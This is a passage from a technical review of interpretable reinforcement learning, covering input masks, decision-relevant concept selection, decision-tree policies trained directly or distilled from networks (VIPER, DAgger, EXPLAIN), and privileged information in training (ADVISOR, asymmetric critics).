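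Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, apply the same idea to policies whose inputs have names, such as position and velocity. Their post hoc method sorts situations into groups and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every input in each group. A masked input lies between its true value *s* and a baseline value *b*, usually its value at the start of an episode:

$$\hat{s}_i = g_i s_i + (1-g_i) b_i$$

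If a car starts at rest and its current velocity is 0.04, a weight of 0.5 means the policy receives a velocity of 0.02. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy chooses nearly the same actions with masked inputs as with the original ones, while a penalty keeps the weights small.

In Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, the policy scored 492 with inputs masked by ASAP and 480 with unmasked inputs, a difference well within the variation between episodes. Masks made from three other attribution methods lowered the score to between 2 and 13. However, the comparison gives ASAP an advantage, because its training directly rewards masks that preserve the policy's actions, while the other methods were designed for different purposes. In Cart-Pole, all four kinds of mask gave the maximum score, so those results don't show which is better.

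An input with zero weight in ASAP may still be relevant, because the weight can be zero when the policy acts just as it would in the baseline situation. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, one group of situations has zero weight on both position and velocity for this reason. Each group has its own weights, and an input that is unimportant in one may be essential in another, so a designer can't use one group's map to decide which sensors to remove. The researchers chose the number of groups by hand after several runs and did not test the explanations on users.

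### One mask for every step

In many control tasks, the same inputs are irrelevant throughout. For such tasks, Senapati and Hanna (2026) add a mask to ordinary deep reinforcement learning in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*. Each input *x<sub>i</sub>* has one adjustable number θ<sub>*i*</sub>, and the network receives σ(θ<sub>*i*</sub>)*x<sub>i</sub>*, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>) lies between 0 and 1. Every θ starts at zero, which halves all the inputs. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network's weights, without any extra objective for detecting irrelevant inputs.

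The researchers tested the mask on 12 simulated control tasks, each with 40 distractors. Half the distractors were random numbers and half were weighted sums of the agent's latest action. With all three learning algorithms tested, agents with ordinary networks did worse than agents that never received the distractors, and the mask closed much of this gap on average. For two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, the researchers changed the distractors' offsets and weights between training and testing, so some of the ordinary agents' lower scores may come from relying on patterns that no longer held rather than from slow learning. PPO was scored on its training episodes, so this can't explain its gap.

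To show why distractors can slow learning even with unlimited data, Senapati and Hanna analyse a linear regression. The outcome is *Y* = *mX* + *c*, where *X* has a standard normal distribution. The model also receives a distractor *D*, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and predicts *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*X* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*D*. The right values are *w*<sub>0</sub> = *c*, *w*<sub>1</sub> = *m* and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0. With step size α, gradient descent on unlimited data changes the first and last weights as follows:

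$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - \alpha\left(w_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2 - c\right)$$

$$w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2}w_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}w_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}c\right)$$

Without the distractor, each step multiplies the error in *w*<sub>0</sub> by 1 − α. With it, the errors in the two weights affect each other, and each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking combination of them by 1 − 0.066α. At a step size of 0.01, halving the error takes 69 steps without the distractor and about 1,050 with it. The distractor averages ½, so its weight can fit part of the constant *c*, and training needs many steps to move that part back to *w*<sub>0</sub>.

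The slowdown in this example depends on the scale of the distractor. If the analyst first rescaled *D* to have mean 0 and variance 1, a common step before training, both errors would shrink by 1 − α and the slowdown would disappear. So although the example shows that more data alone may not make a distractor harmless, a mask isn't necessarily the only remedy.

With a mask, the distractor contributes *w*<sub>2</sub>σ(θ<sub>2</sub>)*D* to the prediction. Gradient descent lowers θ<sub>2</sub>, and so suppresses the distractor, whenever this quantity is positive:

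$$w_2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}w_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}w_2\,\sigma(\theta_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}c\right)$$

The quantity is positive once *w*<sub>0</sub> is close to *c*, unless *w*<sub>2</sub> is already zero, but it can be negative earlier in training. With *c* = 1, *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, it is −0.135, so the mask at first lets more of the distractor through. Senapati and Hanna say only that suppression is typical. In their simulations with 50 random starting points, the masked model reached the right answer faster and more steadily than the unmasked one.

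They also tested whether the mask improves value estimates in a small MDP with one useful input, two actions and random rules for movement. They added 20 irrelevant inputs and trained agents for 2,000 episodes with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. To calculate the true values for comparison, they divided the range of the useful input into 20 states. Over 20 training runs, the masked networks had significantly smaller errors in most of the states, although smaller errors do not always lead to better actions.

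The learned masks were clearest on tasks where the agents did well. When SAC trained the reacher, all but two of the weights ended near 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, the weights stayed between these extremes, although useful inputs still tended to rank above distractors. PPO's mask for Hopper was also unclear. Raising a setting called the temperature can make masks sharper, but if it is too high, training may become unstable and block the wrong inputs. SAC, TD3 and PPO each train one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. Either network could train the mask, but when both trained the same mask, the agents earned almost no reward.

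The mask alone is not a reliable measure of an input's importance. Multiplying an input by 0.1 in the mask and by 10 in the network's first layer has the same effect as multiplying it by 1 in both. In the regression example, θ<sub>2</sub> stops changing once *w*<sub>2</sub> reaches zero, so a distractor that no longer affects the prediction can keep a high mask value.

Senapati and Hanna present the mask as a simple baseline that more complicated methods should beat. Their results support this for inputs that are always irrelevant. CBM, which trains several models of the environment to identify the relevant inputs, did about as well as the simple mask on the two kinds of task its developers had used, but much worse on average over all 12. MaDi, whose mask changes with each observation, did about as well as the simple mask with TD3 but worse with SAC.

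Training a mask on reward alone does little to remove duplicate inputs such as the spare compass. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) presents a method that starts with every input selected and can keep redundant ones if they make values easier to estimate. *TransMASK* (2026), a method for imitation learning, instead divides a fixed total weight among the inputs, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. This suits a designer who wants a short list of inputs. With images, a learned mask may also fail on new scenes, and *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) criticises earlier pixel masks for this.

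### Choosing inputs by the decisions they separate

A designer can also define which inputs are necessary before deciding how to search for them. *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines these as the smallest part of the state that still forms an MDP with the same rewards. With enough data, its statistical method identifies these inputs, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses afterwards. But this definition can include more inputs than a policy needs. In the four-cell grid, the reward depends on both coordinates, so both would stay, although an optimal policy needs only one.

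*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) instead selects inputs based on their relevance to decisions. The inputs are concepts, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the paddle is above the centre", and the list of answers describes each state. Two states with the same description should share an optimal action, which is close to the condition for hiding an input without losing return. The paper's method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), chooses at most *k* concepts from a larger list.

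DRS first needs a policy trained on the full inputs and estimates of its action values *Q*(*s*, *a*). It runs this policy, records the states it visits, and calculates how much each pair of states differs:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \left|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\right|$$

An optimisation program then picks the concepts that leave the smallest total difference between states with the same description. The concepts must also distinguish at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the policy acts differently, or somewhat fewer if that is impossible. Finally, a new policy is trained on these concepts.

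In the corridor example, four pairs of situations require different turns, and each has a difference of 1, for a total of 4. Either the compass or the map alone separates two of these pairs, which lowers the total to 2. Together they separate all four. DRS can therefore detect that each input is half of a solution, although neither raises the reward alone. A spare compass separates the same pairs as the first, so adding it would not lower the total further.

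Something similar happened in MiniGrid, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. DRS usually chose three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing. Two simpler selection methods chose none of them, and their agents performed worse.

Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, but DRS took less than ten minutes on every task. Training the policies takes much longer, often hours. In Pong, 228 concepts could form 2<sup>228</sup> descriptions, but only 1,951 occurred in 200,000 steps.

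Raman and colleagues limit the loss with Abel and colleagues' bound, 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest difference between two states with the same description. They add that if each estimated action value can be off by up to δ, ε grows by up to 4δ. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 can then add up to 800 to the bound, eight times the largest possible loss for rewards between 0 and 1.

They also prove that DRS finds the smallest possible ε if it separates pairs strictly in order of their difference, starting with the largest. They dropped this rule in their experiments because it lowered performance, so the proof doesn't cover the method they tested.

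In those experiments, DRS usually kept a quarter of the concepts. When the agents received the correct answer for every concept, DRS beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in Cart-Pole, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in the Atari game Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When a neural network inferred the answers from images, DRS or a variant that allows for errors was best or nearly best on all four tasks.

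The paper's healthcare result comes from a single simulator of type 1 diabetes, although the abstract also mentions "real-world healthcare environments". The agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, based on concepts about blood glucose, recent meals and earlier doses. DRS scored 44% higher than the best simpler method when it kept a quarter of the concepts, 24% higher with three concepts and 131% higher with ten.

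These percentages depend on how the researchers scaled the returns. They scored a return of −20 as 0 and a return of 40 as 100, a range they based on the performance of their own policies. On this scale, a rise in return from 0 to 8.8 is a gain of 44%. If the scale started at −40, the same rise would be a gain of 22%. DRS chose better concepts than the alternatives in this simulator, but the percentages are weak evidence of how much a patient would benefit.

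The claim that DRS recovers human-chosen sets of concepts is based on a bird-classification dataset, where DRS picked the same 112 of 312 concepts as earlier researchers. Simply choosing the concepts that vary most gave the same set, so this test does not show an advantage for DRS.

Concepts with clear meanings also let people correct an agent's mistakes. Raman and colleagues simulated a user who corrected a random half of the concepts for agents with deliberately weakened training. Agents with DRS's concepts earned more reward than those with the alternatives on all four tasks, by 87% in MiniGrid but only 0.5% in Boxing. The policies were still neural networks, with two layers of 64 units in Cart-Pole.

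## How to train a policy that sees less or must stay simple

After choosing a policy's inputs, designers have to train it, and they may also want it to take a simple form, such as a small decision tree. They can train the simple policy directly on reward, or train a neural network first and have the simple policy copy it. Either way, training can use privileged information, meaning inputs that the finished policy will not receive. For example, training in a simulator can use the exact position of every object, even if the robot will only have a camera.

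### Asking questions before acting

Most deep reinforcement learning improves a network by changing its weights in small steps. This doesn't work for an ordinary decision tree, because a question is either in the tree or not. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by turning the questions into actions.

For each input, the agent receives a lower and an upper bound on the current value. At first the bounds cover the input's whole range, so they give no information about the value. The agent can then take an ordinary action or test whether an input is at most some value. A test tightens one bound without changing the environment. An ordinary action advances the environment and resets all the bounds to their full ranges.

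With *n* inputs and *p* possible cut points for each, the agent can choose from *n* × *p* questions. The cut points divide the current range evenly. If *p* is 3 and an input lies between 0 and 1, the agent can ask whether the value is at most 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Once it knows that the value is at most 0.5, it can use the same three actions to ask about 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. The agent receives a fixed reward ζ for each question, which Topin and colleagues set to a small negative number so that the agent asks only useful questions.

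In the four-cell grid from earlier sections, the agent might ask whether it is in the left column, then move right if it is and down if it isn't. This is the best one-question tree. To write down the tree for any such policy, a program looks up what the policy does with the widest bounds. If the policy asks a question, the program follows both answers and repeats the lookup for each, until every branch ends in an ordinary action.

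The method works only if the policy chooses its actions from the bounds alone, even if the full state is observable in the original problem. A policy that could also read the state would not need to query it, and its actions could depend on the state in ways that no small tree can represent. Kohler and colleagues point out that, under this restriction, training the tree amounts to finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for a POMDP, which is NP-hard in general.

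Topin and colleagues reported that, in a task where an agent has to make items in the right order, the best version of their method produced trees 3.9 questions deep on average. Trees from VIPER, a copying method described below, earned the same reward but were 5.7 to 6.0 questions deep.

### Why the training usually fails

Kohler and colleagues tested this approach on the four-cell grid, where they knew the best tree. They created 100 versions of the problem with different question rewards between 0 and 1, and ran each of six algorithms 100 times on every version. The one-question tree is the best deterministic policy for almost all of these rewards. But the algorithms most often produced a tree with no questions, which always makes the same move. With a question reward of 0.5, Q-learning did so in nearly all of its 100 runs.

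The algorithms reliably found the best policy when the question reward was outside this range, but there the best policy is trivial. If questions earn nothing or carry a penalty, the agent should repeat one move, and if they earn 1 or more, it should ask questions forever.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the question reward at 0.5 and tried many combinations of learning rates, exploration rates and other settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each. Q-learning found the best tree in about 3% of runs, but it found the best policy in about 50% when it could see the state and did not have to produce a tree.

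Both percentages are averages over good and bad settings. With the best of 768 combinations of settings, asymmetric Q-learning, a variant that uses the hidden state during training, found the best tree in all ten runs. Still, needing such a search for a world of four cells is discouraging.

The update rule helps to explain the failures. In its basic form, Q-learning moves the estimated value of an action towards

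$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

where *r* is the reward and *o′* is the next observation. Suppose the agent has just learned that it is in the left column. Whichever way it moves, it earns 0, and its bounds return to their widest setting. The next observation is therefore the same whether the agent moved towards the goal or pushed against a wall, so all four moves have the same target. Topin and colleagues had noticed this problem and changed the update to deal with it. Some of the settings in the 2026 experiment also carried rewards back over several steps, which can help to tell the moves apart.

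The way Kohler and colleagues counted time also matters. In their version, every question takes a full time step, with the usual discount factor of 0.99. An agent that asks one question before each move can then collect the goal's reward only on every other step. With a question reward of 0.5, their formulas and the corrected coin-toss value from an earlier section give these averages:

| Policy | Average value |
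|---|---|
| Toss a coin between right and down, without asking | 98.3 |
| Ask about the column, then move right or down | 73.9 |
| Ask questions forever | 50.0 |
| Always move right | 49.75 |

With no reward for questions, the one-question tree would have a value of only 48.8, less than always moving right. Questions therefore need a positive reward here, although the original aim was to discourage unnecessary ones. The coin toss has a higher value than any of the trees, so searching among random policies favors not asking questions.

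Topin and colleagues used a second discount factor, close to 1, for question steps. If it were exactly 1 in the grid, the one-question tree would be the best deterministic policy for any penalty up to about 0.49 per question. The grid results may therefore overstate the difficulty of the original method, although the bounds still return to their widest setting after every move.

Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce Topin and colleagues' results on Cart-Pole, where the maximum score is 200. Topin and colleagues had reported averages of about 199 for trees at most two questions deep, trained with versions of DQN and PPO. In the new runs, the best settings averaged only 53 with DQN and 139 with PPO. Some trees scored 160 or more, but the most common ones scored about 10 because they repeated one action or one question forever.

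Kohler and colleagues didn't replicate the original study exactly. The original paper doesn't fully describe how it limited the trees' depth, although it suggests blocking further questions after a set number. They instead penalised extra questions or ended the episode, and they didn't rerun the algorithm that had scored a perfect 200. Their results still show that the method is sensitive to details that a user would have to get right.

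### A case where direct training works

Classification can also be written as a decision problem. The agent asks questions about an example, then labels it and earns a reward if the label is correct. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies Topin and colleagues' construction to this problem. After each label, the program draws a new example at random.

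The agent still can't see the whole example, but the bounds now contain everything it needs to predict what will happen next. If 30 training examples fit the current bounds and 12 of them would give the answer yes, the chance of a yes is 40%, whatever the agent did before. In the grid, by contrast, the chance that an agent in the left column is in the top row depends on its earlier moves, and therefore on its policy, which changes during training.

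Kohler and colleagues tested this on four labelled points with 200 different rewards for asking a question. The standard algorithms consistently found the best tree. They conclude that partial observability is the main obstacle in other problems. The comparison supports this, but part of the improvement could come from classification also removing the need to plan ahead, since the label chosen for one example doesn't affect the next.

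They advise researchers to work on methods that copy networks or on trees with a fixed structure, and they think further attempts to overcome the partial observability are a poor direction.

### Trees trained by gradient

With a fixed structure, designers choose the tree's shape before training, for example three questions on every path. Training adjusts the questions and the action at the end of each path. The policy receives the whole state at every step and evaluates all its questions at once, so no question steps or returning bounds interfere with learning.

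A yes-or-no question still has no useful gradient, because a small change in its threshold usually doesn't change the tree's output. One solution is to soften the questions during training. A soft question sends an input down both branches with different weights, and the tree averages the results, so small changes in the threshold change the output smoothly.

Turning a soft tree back into an ordinary one can change its decisions. Suppose a question gives the "yes" branch a weight of 0.45 and the "no" branch 0.55. The "yes" branch always chooses right, while the "no" branch chooses right with probability 0.4 and left with probability 0.6. The soft tree chooses right with probability 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67. An ordinary tree would follow only the "no" branch, which has the larger weight, and choose left, the more likely action there.

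*Mitigating information loss in tree-based reinforcement learning via direct optimization* (Marton and others, 2025) addresses this kind of problem, and Kohler and colleagues describe its method as one of several that train trees with PPO and can perform well. Training trees directly can therefore work, and the grid results apply mainly to agents that make queries one step at a time. However, Marton and others report that direct training often needs extra measures, such as changing the batch size during training, to perform as well as copying. Designers also have to guess the tree's shape, because a tree that is too small can't represent a good policy and one that is too large may need pruning before people can read it.

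### Copying a trained network

Distillation avoids much of this difficulty by first training an unrestricted neural network and then fitting a simple policy to its actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the simple policy to imitate recordings of an expert, as in the earlier driving examples, except that the expert is the network. But one mistake can take the simple policy into a situation absent from the recordings, where it may make more mistakes.

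DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects data from these situations too. With a decision tree as the student, it works as follows:

1. Let the expert network act, and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Train a tree on all the recorded data.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the expert would have done in each state the tree reached.
4. Add these records to the data and return to step 2.
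5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Every disagreement with the expert counts equally in DAgger, although some cost much more than others. A wrong push in Cart-Pole hardly matters when the pole is upright and still, but may end the episode when it is about to fall. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore use the expert's estimated values as well as its actions. If *V<sup>E</sup>* and *Q<sup>E</sup>* are the expert's values, the reward that a student π loses over an episode of *T* steps is exactly

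$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\left[V^E(s_t) - Q^E(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

where the states are those that the student itself reaches. This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so their algorithm, Q-DAgger, gives each state a weight instead:

$$w(s) = V^E(s) - \min_a Q^E(s,a)$$

Each state's weight is the loss from taking the worst action there. VIPER, the version for decision trees, follows the steps above but resamples the data before training each tree so that states with high weights appear more often. An ordinary tree-learning program can then fit the resampled data.

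Bastani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor. In one version, an agent starts in the middle. The expert walks left and goes down through an exit near the end for a reward of 30. Walking past this exit gives no reward, and reaching the right-hand end of the corridor gives 29.5. A student that always goes left disagrees with the expert on only one of its ten moves but gets no reward. A student that always goes right disagrees on nine of ten moves and gets 29.5. Counting disagreements therefore favours the first student, even though it loses far more reward than the second.

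VIPER's weights don't help in this example. In the corridor, trying to go down where there is no exit ends the episode without reward, so the worst action lowers the return by 30 at every position where the students disagree with the expert. These states all get the same weight, so the student that always goes left still looks better. The weights help only when the worst possible mistake is much worse in some states than in others.

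VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger in Atari Pong, where the trees received positions and velocities instead of images. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459. Even 127 nodes are a lot to read, but the researchers mainly wanted trees that a computer could check.

In a simpler Pong game, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that scored perfectly in testing. A checking program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. The researchers identified the part of the tree responsible, added a question at the top that led to a safer action, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

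VIPER doesn't necessarily find the smallest tree for a given performance. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points this out and optimises the tree directly instead. VIPER can miss the smallest tree partly because the expert may make arbitrary choices that a small tree can't copy. At the goal of the four-cell grid, every move is equally good. If the expert happens to go left there, it uses three different actions in the grid, while a one-question tree can use only two.

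Kohler and colleagues found that how Q-learning broke ties between equally good actions affected the trees copied from the expert, although the expert was optimal either way. Random tie-breaking consistently gave more optimal trees than always choosing the first action on a list. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found the best one-question tree.

### Copying the important decisions from a fixed dataset

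DAgger and VIPER need an expert they can query throughout training. EXPLAIN, the method presented in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), needs only a fixed set of recordings that include the expert's estimated value for every action. It trains a linear policy, which computes a weighted sum for each action and converts the sums into probabilities.

EXPLAIN uses the expert's advantage function, *A<sup>E</sup>*(*s*, *a*) = *Q<sup>E</sup>*(*s*, *a*) − *V<sup>E</sup>*(*s*), which measures how much better or worse an action is than following the expert. Training raises the student's expected advantage and also keeps its probabilities close to the expert's:

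$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^E(s,a)\Bigr] - \eta \sum_{s,a}\bigl(\pi(a|s)-\pi_E(a|s)\bigr)^2$$

The setting η determines how much closeness counts. Suppose a trading policy loses 0.01 on a mistake in a quiet market and 5 on a mistake during a price jump. A hundred mistakes in quiet periods then lose less than one during a jump, so training should focus a simple student on the jumps.

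Dispoto and colleagues derive the method from a lower bound on the student's return, but the bound has little practical use. Its penalty for differences between the two policies contains the factor γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 495,000 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing once the action probabilities in any state differ by a total of more than about 0.014. The algorithm replaces this factor with η, which the researchers set to 0.01 or 0.001 in their control experiments.

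In a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, adding the advantage term gave a higher and steadier return than copying alone. The researchers had designed the task so that many actions had the same effect, and plain copying wastes effort in such cases. In Mountain Car, with 50 actions, copying alone was enough. The researchers call the resulting policy clearly interpretable, but with two inputs and 50 actions it has 100 weights.

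The trading experiment gave a simpler rule. The expert was a set of tree-based models trained on many market measurements. Judging by its largest weights, the linear student mainly compared the volumes that traders were offering to buy and sell at the best prices. It bought when the buying volume was larger and sold when the selling volume was larger. This was profitable in the simulation, which had no transaction costs. A fixed dataset still contains only the situations that the expert reached, which is the weakness DAgger was meant to fix.

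### When the expert sees more than the student

Copying can go badly wrong if the expert uses information that the student doesn't have. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with several doors. The first has a fixed code and gives a reward of 1 if the agent enters the code correctly. The others need no code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2.

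Suppose there are four doors. Three are unlocked, and one of these gives a reward of 2 while the other two give −2. The fourth opens with a code and gives 1. An expert that knows which door has the 2 always opens it. The student can't see which door that is, so it can only learn from the expert to open each of the three unlocked doors a third of the time. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. The best policy for the student is to enter the code and earn 1, but the expert never demonstrates this.

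More training on reward may not fix this, because the student has learned to avoid the locked door and would have to discover the code by chance. A random guess at a five-digit code succeeds, on average, once in 100,000 attempts.

Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging happens in general. If the student can represent any policy on its own observations, copying gives

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a|o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a|S) \mid \text{the student observes } o\right]$$

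where *S* is the state, which the student can't fully see. They call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap.

Averaging isn't always harmful. If both coordinates of the four-cell grid are hidden from the student, and the expert chooses evenly between right and down wherever both are equally good, the student learns the fair coin toss, which is a very good memoryless policy, as shown in an earlier section. But averaging does hurt in another of their examples, where the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student can see only one square ahead. If each end is 20 squares from the start, a student that copies an expert who sees everything wanders at random until it sees an end, and takes 381 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 39 if it chooses a direction and sticks to it.

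Designers who distil a full-input network into a policy with fewer inputs run the same risk. One precaution is to give the expert the same restricted inputs. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, students trained by copying did nearly as well as possible when the expert could see exactly as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly farther.

A small tree can have a similar problem even if it receives every input, because all states that reach the same leaf get the same action. Topin and colleagues show this with a three-lane road. The first lane is safe but gives 10% less reward, while the other two have potholes. A good expert weaves between lanes to avoid the potholes. A small tree can't store all their positions, so VIPER's copies of the expert hit potholes and got little reward. Trees trained directly, with the same depth limit, learned to stay in the safe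 lane.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, combines copying the expert with training on reward and adjusts the balance in each state. An auxiliary policy tries to copy the expert from the student's observations, and *d* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's. Copying gets the weight *e*<sup>−α*d*</sup> and reward gets the rest. In the four-door example, the auxiliary policy gives the good door a probability of ⅓, so *d* is ln 3 and the weight on copying is 3<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 4, that weight is about 1% when the student chooses a door.

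ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 on the door task. The best scores among the other methods were −0.59 for copying alone, 0 for training on reward alone and −0.17 for existing combinations of the two. On a navigation task with realistic images, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 76.7% for copying and 79.0% for training on reward. On another, where the agent had to find an object, it succeeded in 29.9% of attempts, compared with 31.6% for training on reward alone, although it learned faster at first.

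### Privileged information that only judges the student

Training can also use hidden information without having the student copy an agent that has it. Algorithms such as PPO train a critic, the network that estimates values, alongside the policy. The agent needs only the policy after training, so the critic can receive the full state even if the policy can't. Researchers call this asymmetric learning.

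In asymmetric Q-learning, one table *Q*(*o*, *a*) contains values for the student's observations, and a second table *U*(*x*, *a*) contains values for the full state *x*. The student chooses its actions from *Q*. After each step, the algorithm moves both tables towards the same target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, U\bigl(x', \arg\max_{a'} Q(o', a')\bigr)$$

The student's own table determines the next action, and the state-based table *U* gives its value. The designers discard *U* after training.

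This removes the tie in the four-cell grid. If the question reward is 0.5, the values for the best tree are accurate, and both cells in the left column are equally likely, the average target from that column is 73.6 for moving right, 73.1 for moving down and 72.7 for moving left. Ordinary Q-learning had the same target for all three moves. Kohler and colleagues found that the asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa produced the best tree more often than the ordinary versions, but still not reliably across question rewards. They also note that Topin and colleagues had used an equivalent method, with neural networks, before others described it formally.

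A critic that sees everything avoids the averaging problem in the door example. It estimates each door's value in each episode, and over many episodes the student learns that an unlocked door earns −0.67 on average and the correct code earns 1. The student still has to try the correct code at least once before it can learn from the critic that the code is worthwhile.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains mathematically why such a critic can help. The student acts on an agent state, a summary of its past observations and actions. Two histories can produce the same summary even though they imply different things about the environment, a problem known as aliasing. A critic given only the summary can therefore settle on wrong values, however much data it gets. It needs both the summary and the environment's state,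 which together contain everything that affects what happens next. Earlier methods that gave the critic only the environment's state could push the policy in the wrong direction.

Lambrechts and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error after a finite amount of training, for critics and policies based on weighted sums of features. The bound for the ordinary algorithm includes terms for aliasing that disappear when the critic also sees the state. This suggests that privileged information helps most when the student's observations are most ambiguous. But comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that the asymmetric algorithm learns faster on any particular task.

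The theory also assumes a particular way of sampling states, which can be done by letting the policy act for a random number of steps before each sample, about 100 on average at γ = 0.99. Kohler and colleagues did not test the theoretical algorithms, which they consider impractical for training trees because such estimates are resource-intensive.

### Predicting named variables from images

An asymmetric critic can improve training, but it doesn't make the final policy easier to read. Lanier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use privileged information to give the policy meaningful inputs. One network looks at a few recent images and predicts named variables, such as a cart's position and velocity. A second network chooses an action from these predictions. The true values are available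 during training, and both networks train together on

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \beta L_{\text{prediction}}$$

where β sets the importance of accurate predictions. The policy acts on the predicted values even during training, so it learns to cope with errors. Designers can also add *K* unnamed variables for information that the named ones miss, at some cost to readability.

The researchers tested the method on six versions of standard control tasks. In Acrobot, it learned from images about as well as an agent that received the true state. It learned faster than ordinary image-based training in both versions of Cart-Pole, in Pendulum and in Reacher. It did worse than ordinary training in Mountain Car, where adding two unnamed variables helped.

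Training the two networks separately usually worked less well than training them together. A policy trained first on true values and then connected to the predictor nearly always performed poorly, because it had never encountered prediction errors. Training the predictor first worked better, and matched joint training in Reacher.

Lanier and colleagues measure interpretability by how closely the predictions match the true variables. In Acrobot, the mean squared error was 0.78, compared with 16,260 for the internal numbers of an ordinary image-based network. We can learn little from this comparison, because nobody trained the ordinary network to put those variables in those positions or on that scale, and it could contain the same information in another form.

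A small error can also be misleading. The mean squared error in Mountain Car was only 0.0003, or a typical error of about 0.017. But the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so an error of that size in the velocity would be serious. This might help explain the weaker result there, although the paper doesn't report the errors for each variable.

The predictions show the policy's estimate of the car's or the pole's state, so a person can check whether a bad action followed from a wrong prediction. The rule that turns the predictions into actions is still a neural network. Designers could replace it with a small decision tree that splits on positions and speeds instead of pixels, but Lanier and colleagues did not test this.

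## What simpler kinds of policy cost in performance

How much return a policy loses by taking a simple form depends on the task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of simple policy on 16 tasks, measuring each policy's return and estimating how hard it is to read.

### Forty thousand copies of trained networks

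In the 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues took expert networks that other researchers had trained and copied them by behavioural cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger, the distillation methods described in the previous section. The copies were linear rules, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, while an oblique tree can test a weighted sum, such as whether the position plus twice the velocity is below 1. The trees came in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes, and the largest network had two layers of 16 units.

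This produced roughly 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for eight simple control tasks, such as Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. Another 5,000 were for four robots in the MuJoCo simulator that swim, hop, walk or run. About 400 were for four Atari games, where the copies received lists of object properties instead of pixels.

On the simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched their experts. On the robots and the Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best copying method (DAgger for the robots and Q-DAgger for the games). These averages cover every kind and size of copy, including four-node trees for games with more than 180 inputs, so they describe a typical simple policy rather than the best one. Small networks tended to score highest on the control tasks, and trees on Atari.

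### Writing out every operation

To compare the readability of a tree and a network, the researchers used two proxies for simulatability that apply to both. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action to estimate the work of following one decision, and the size of its program in bytes to estimate the work of reading the whole policy.

Both measurements depend on how a programmer writes the policy. One short line that calls a software library can run thousands of multiplications. When the researchers measured policies written with such calls, small and large policies of the same kind got almost the same values. They therefore "unfolded" every policy into a plain Python program that lists each operation and runs them in order.

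One of their unfolded policies is a linear rule for Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from earlier sections. With position *x* and velocity *v*, the program computes three scores:

$$y_{\text{left}} = 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$$

$$y_{\text{coast}} = -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$$

$$y_{\text{right}} = -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$$

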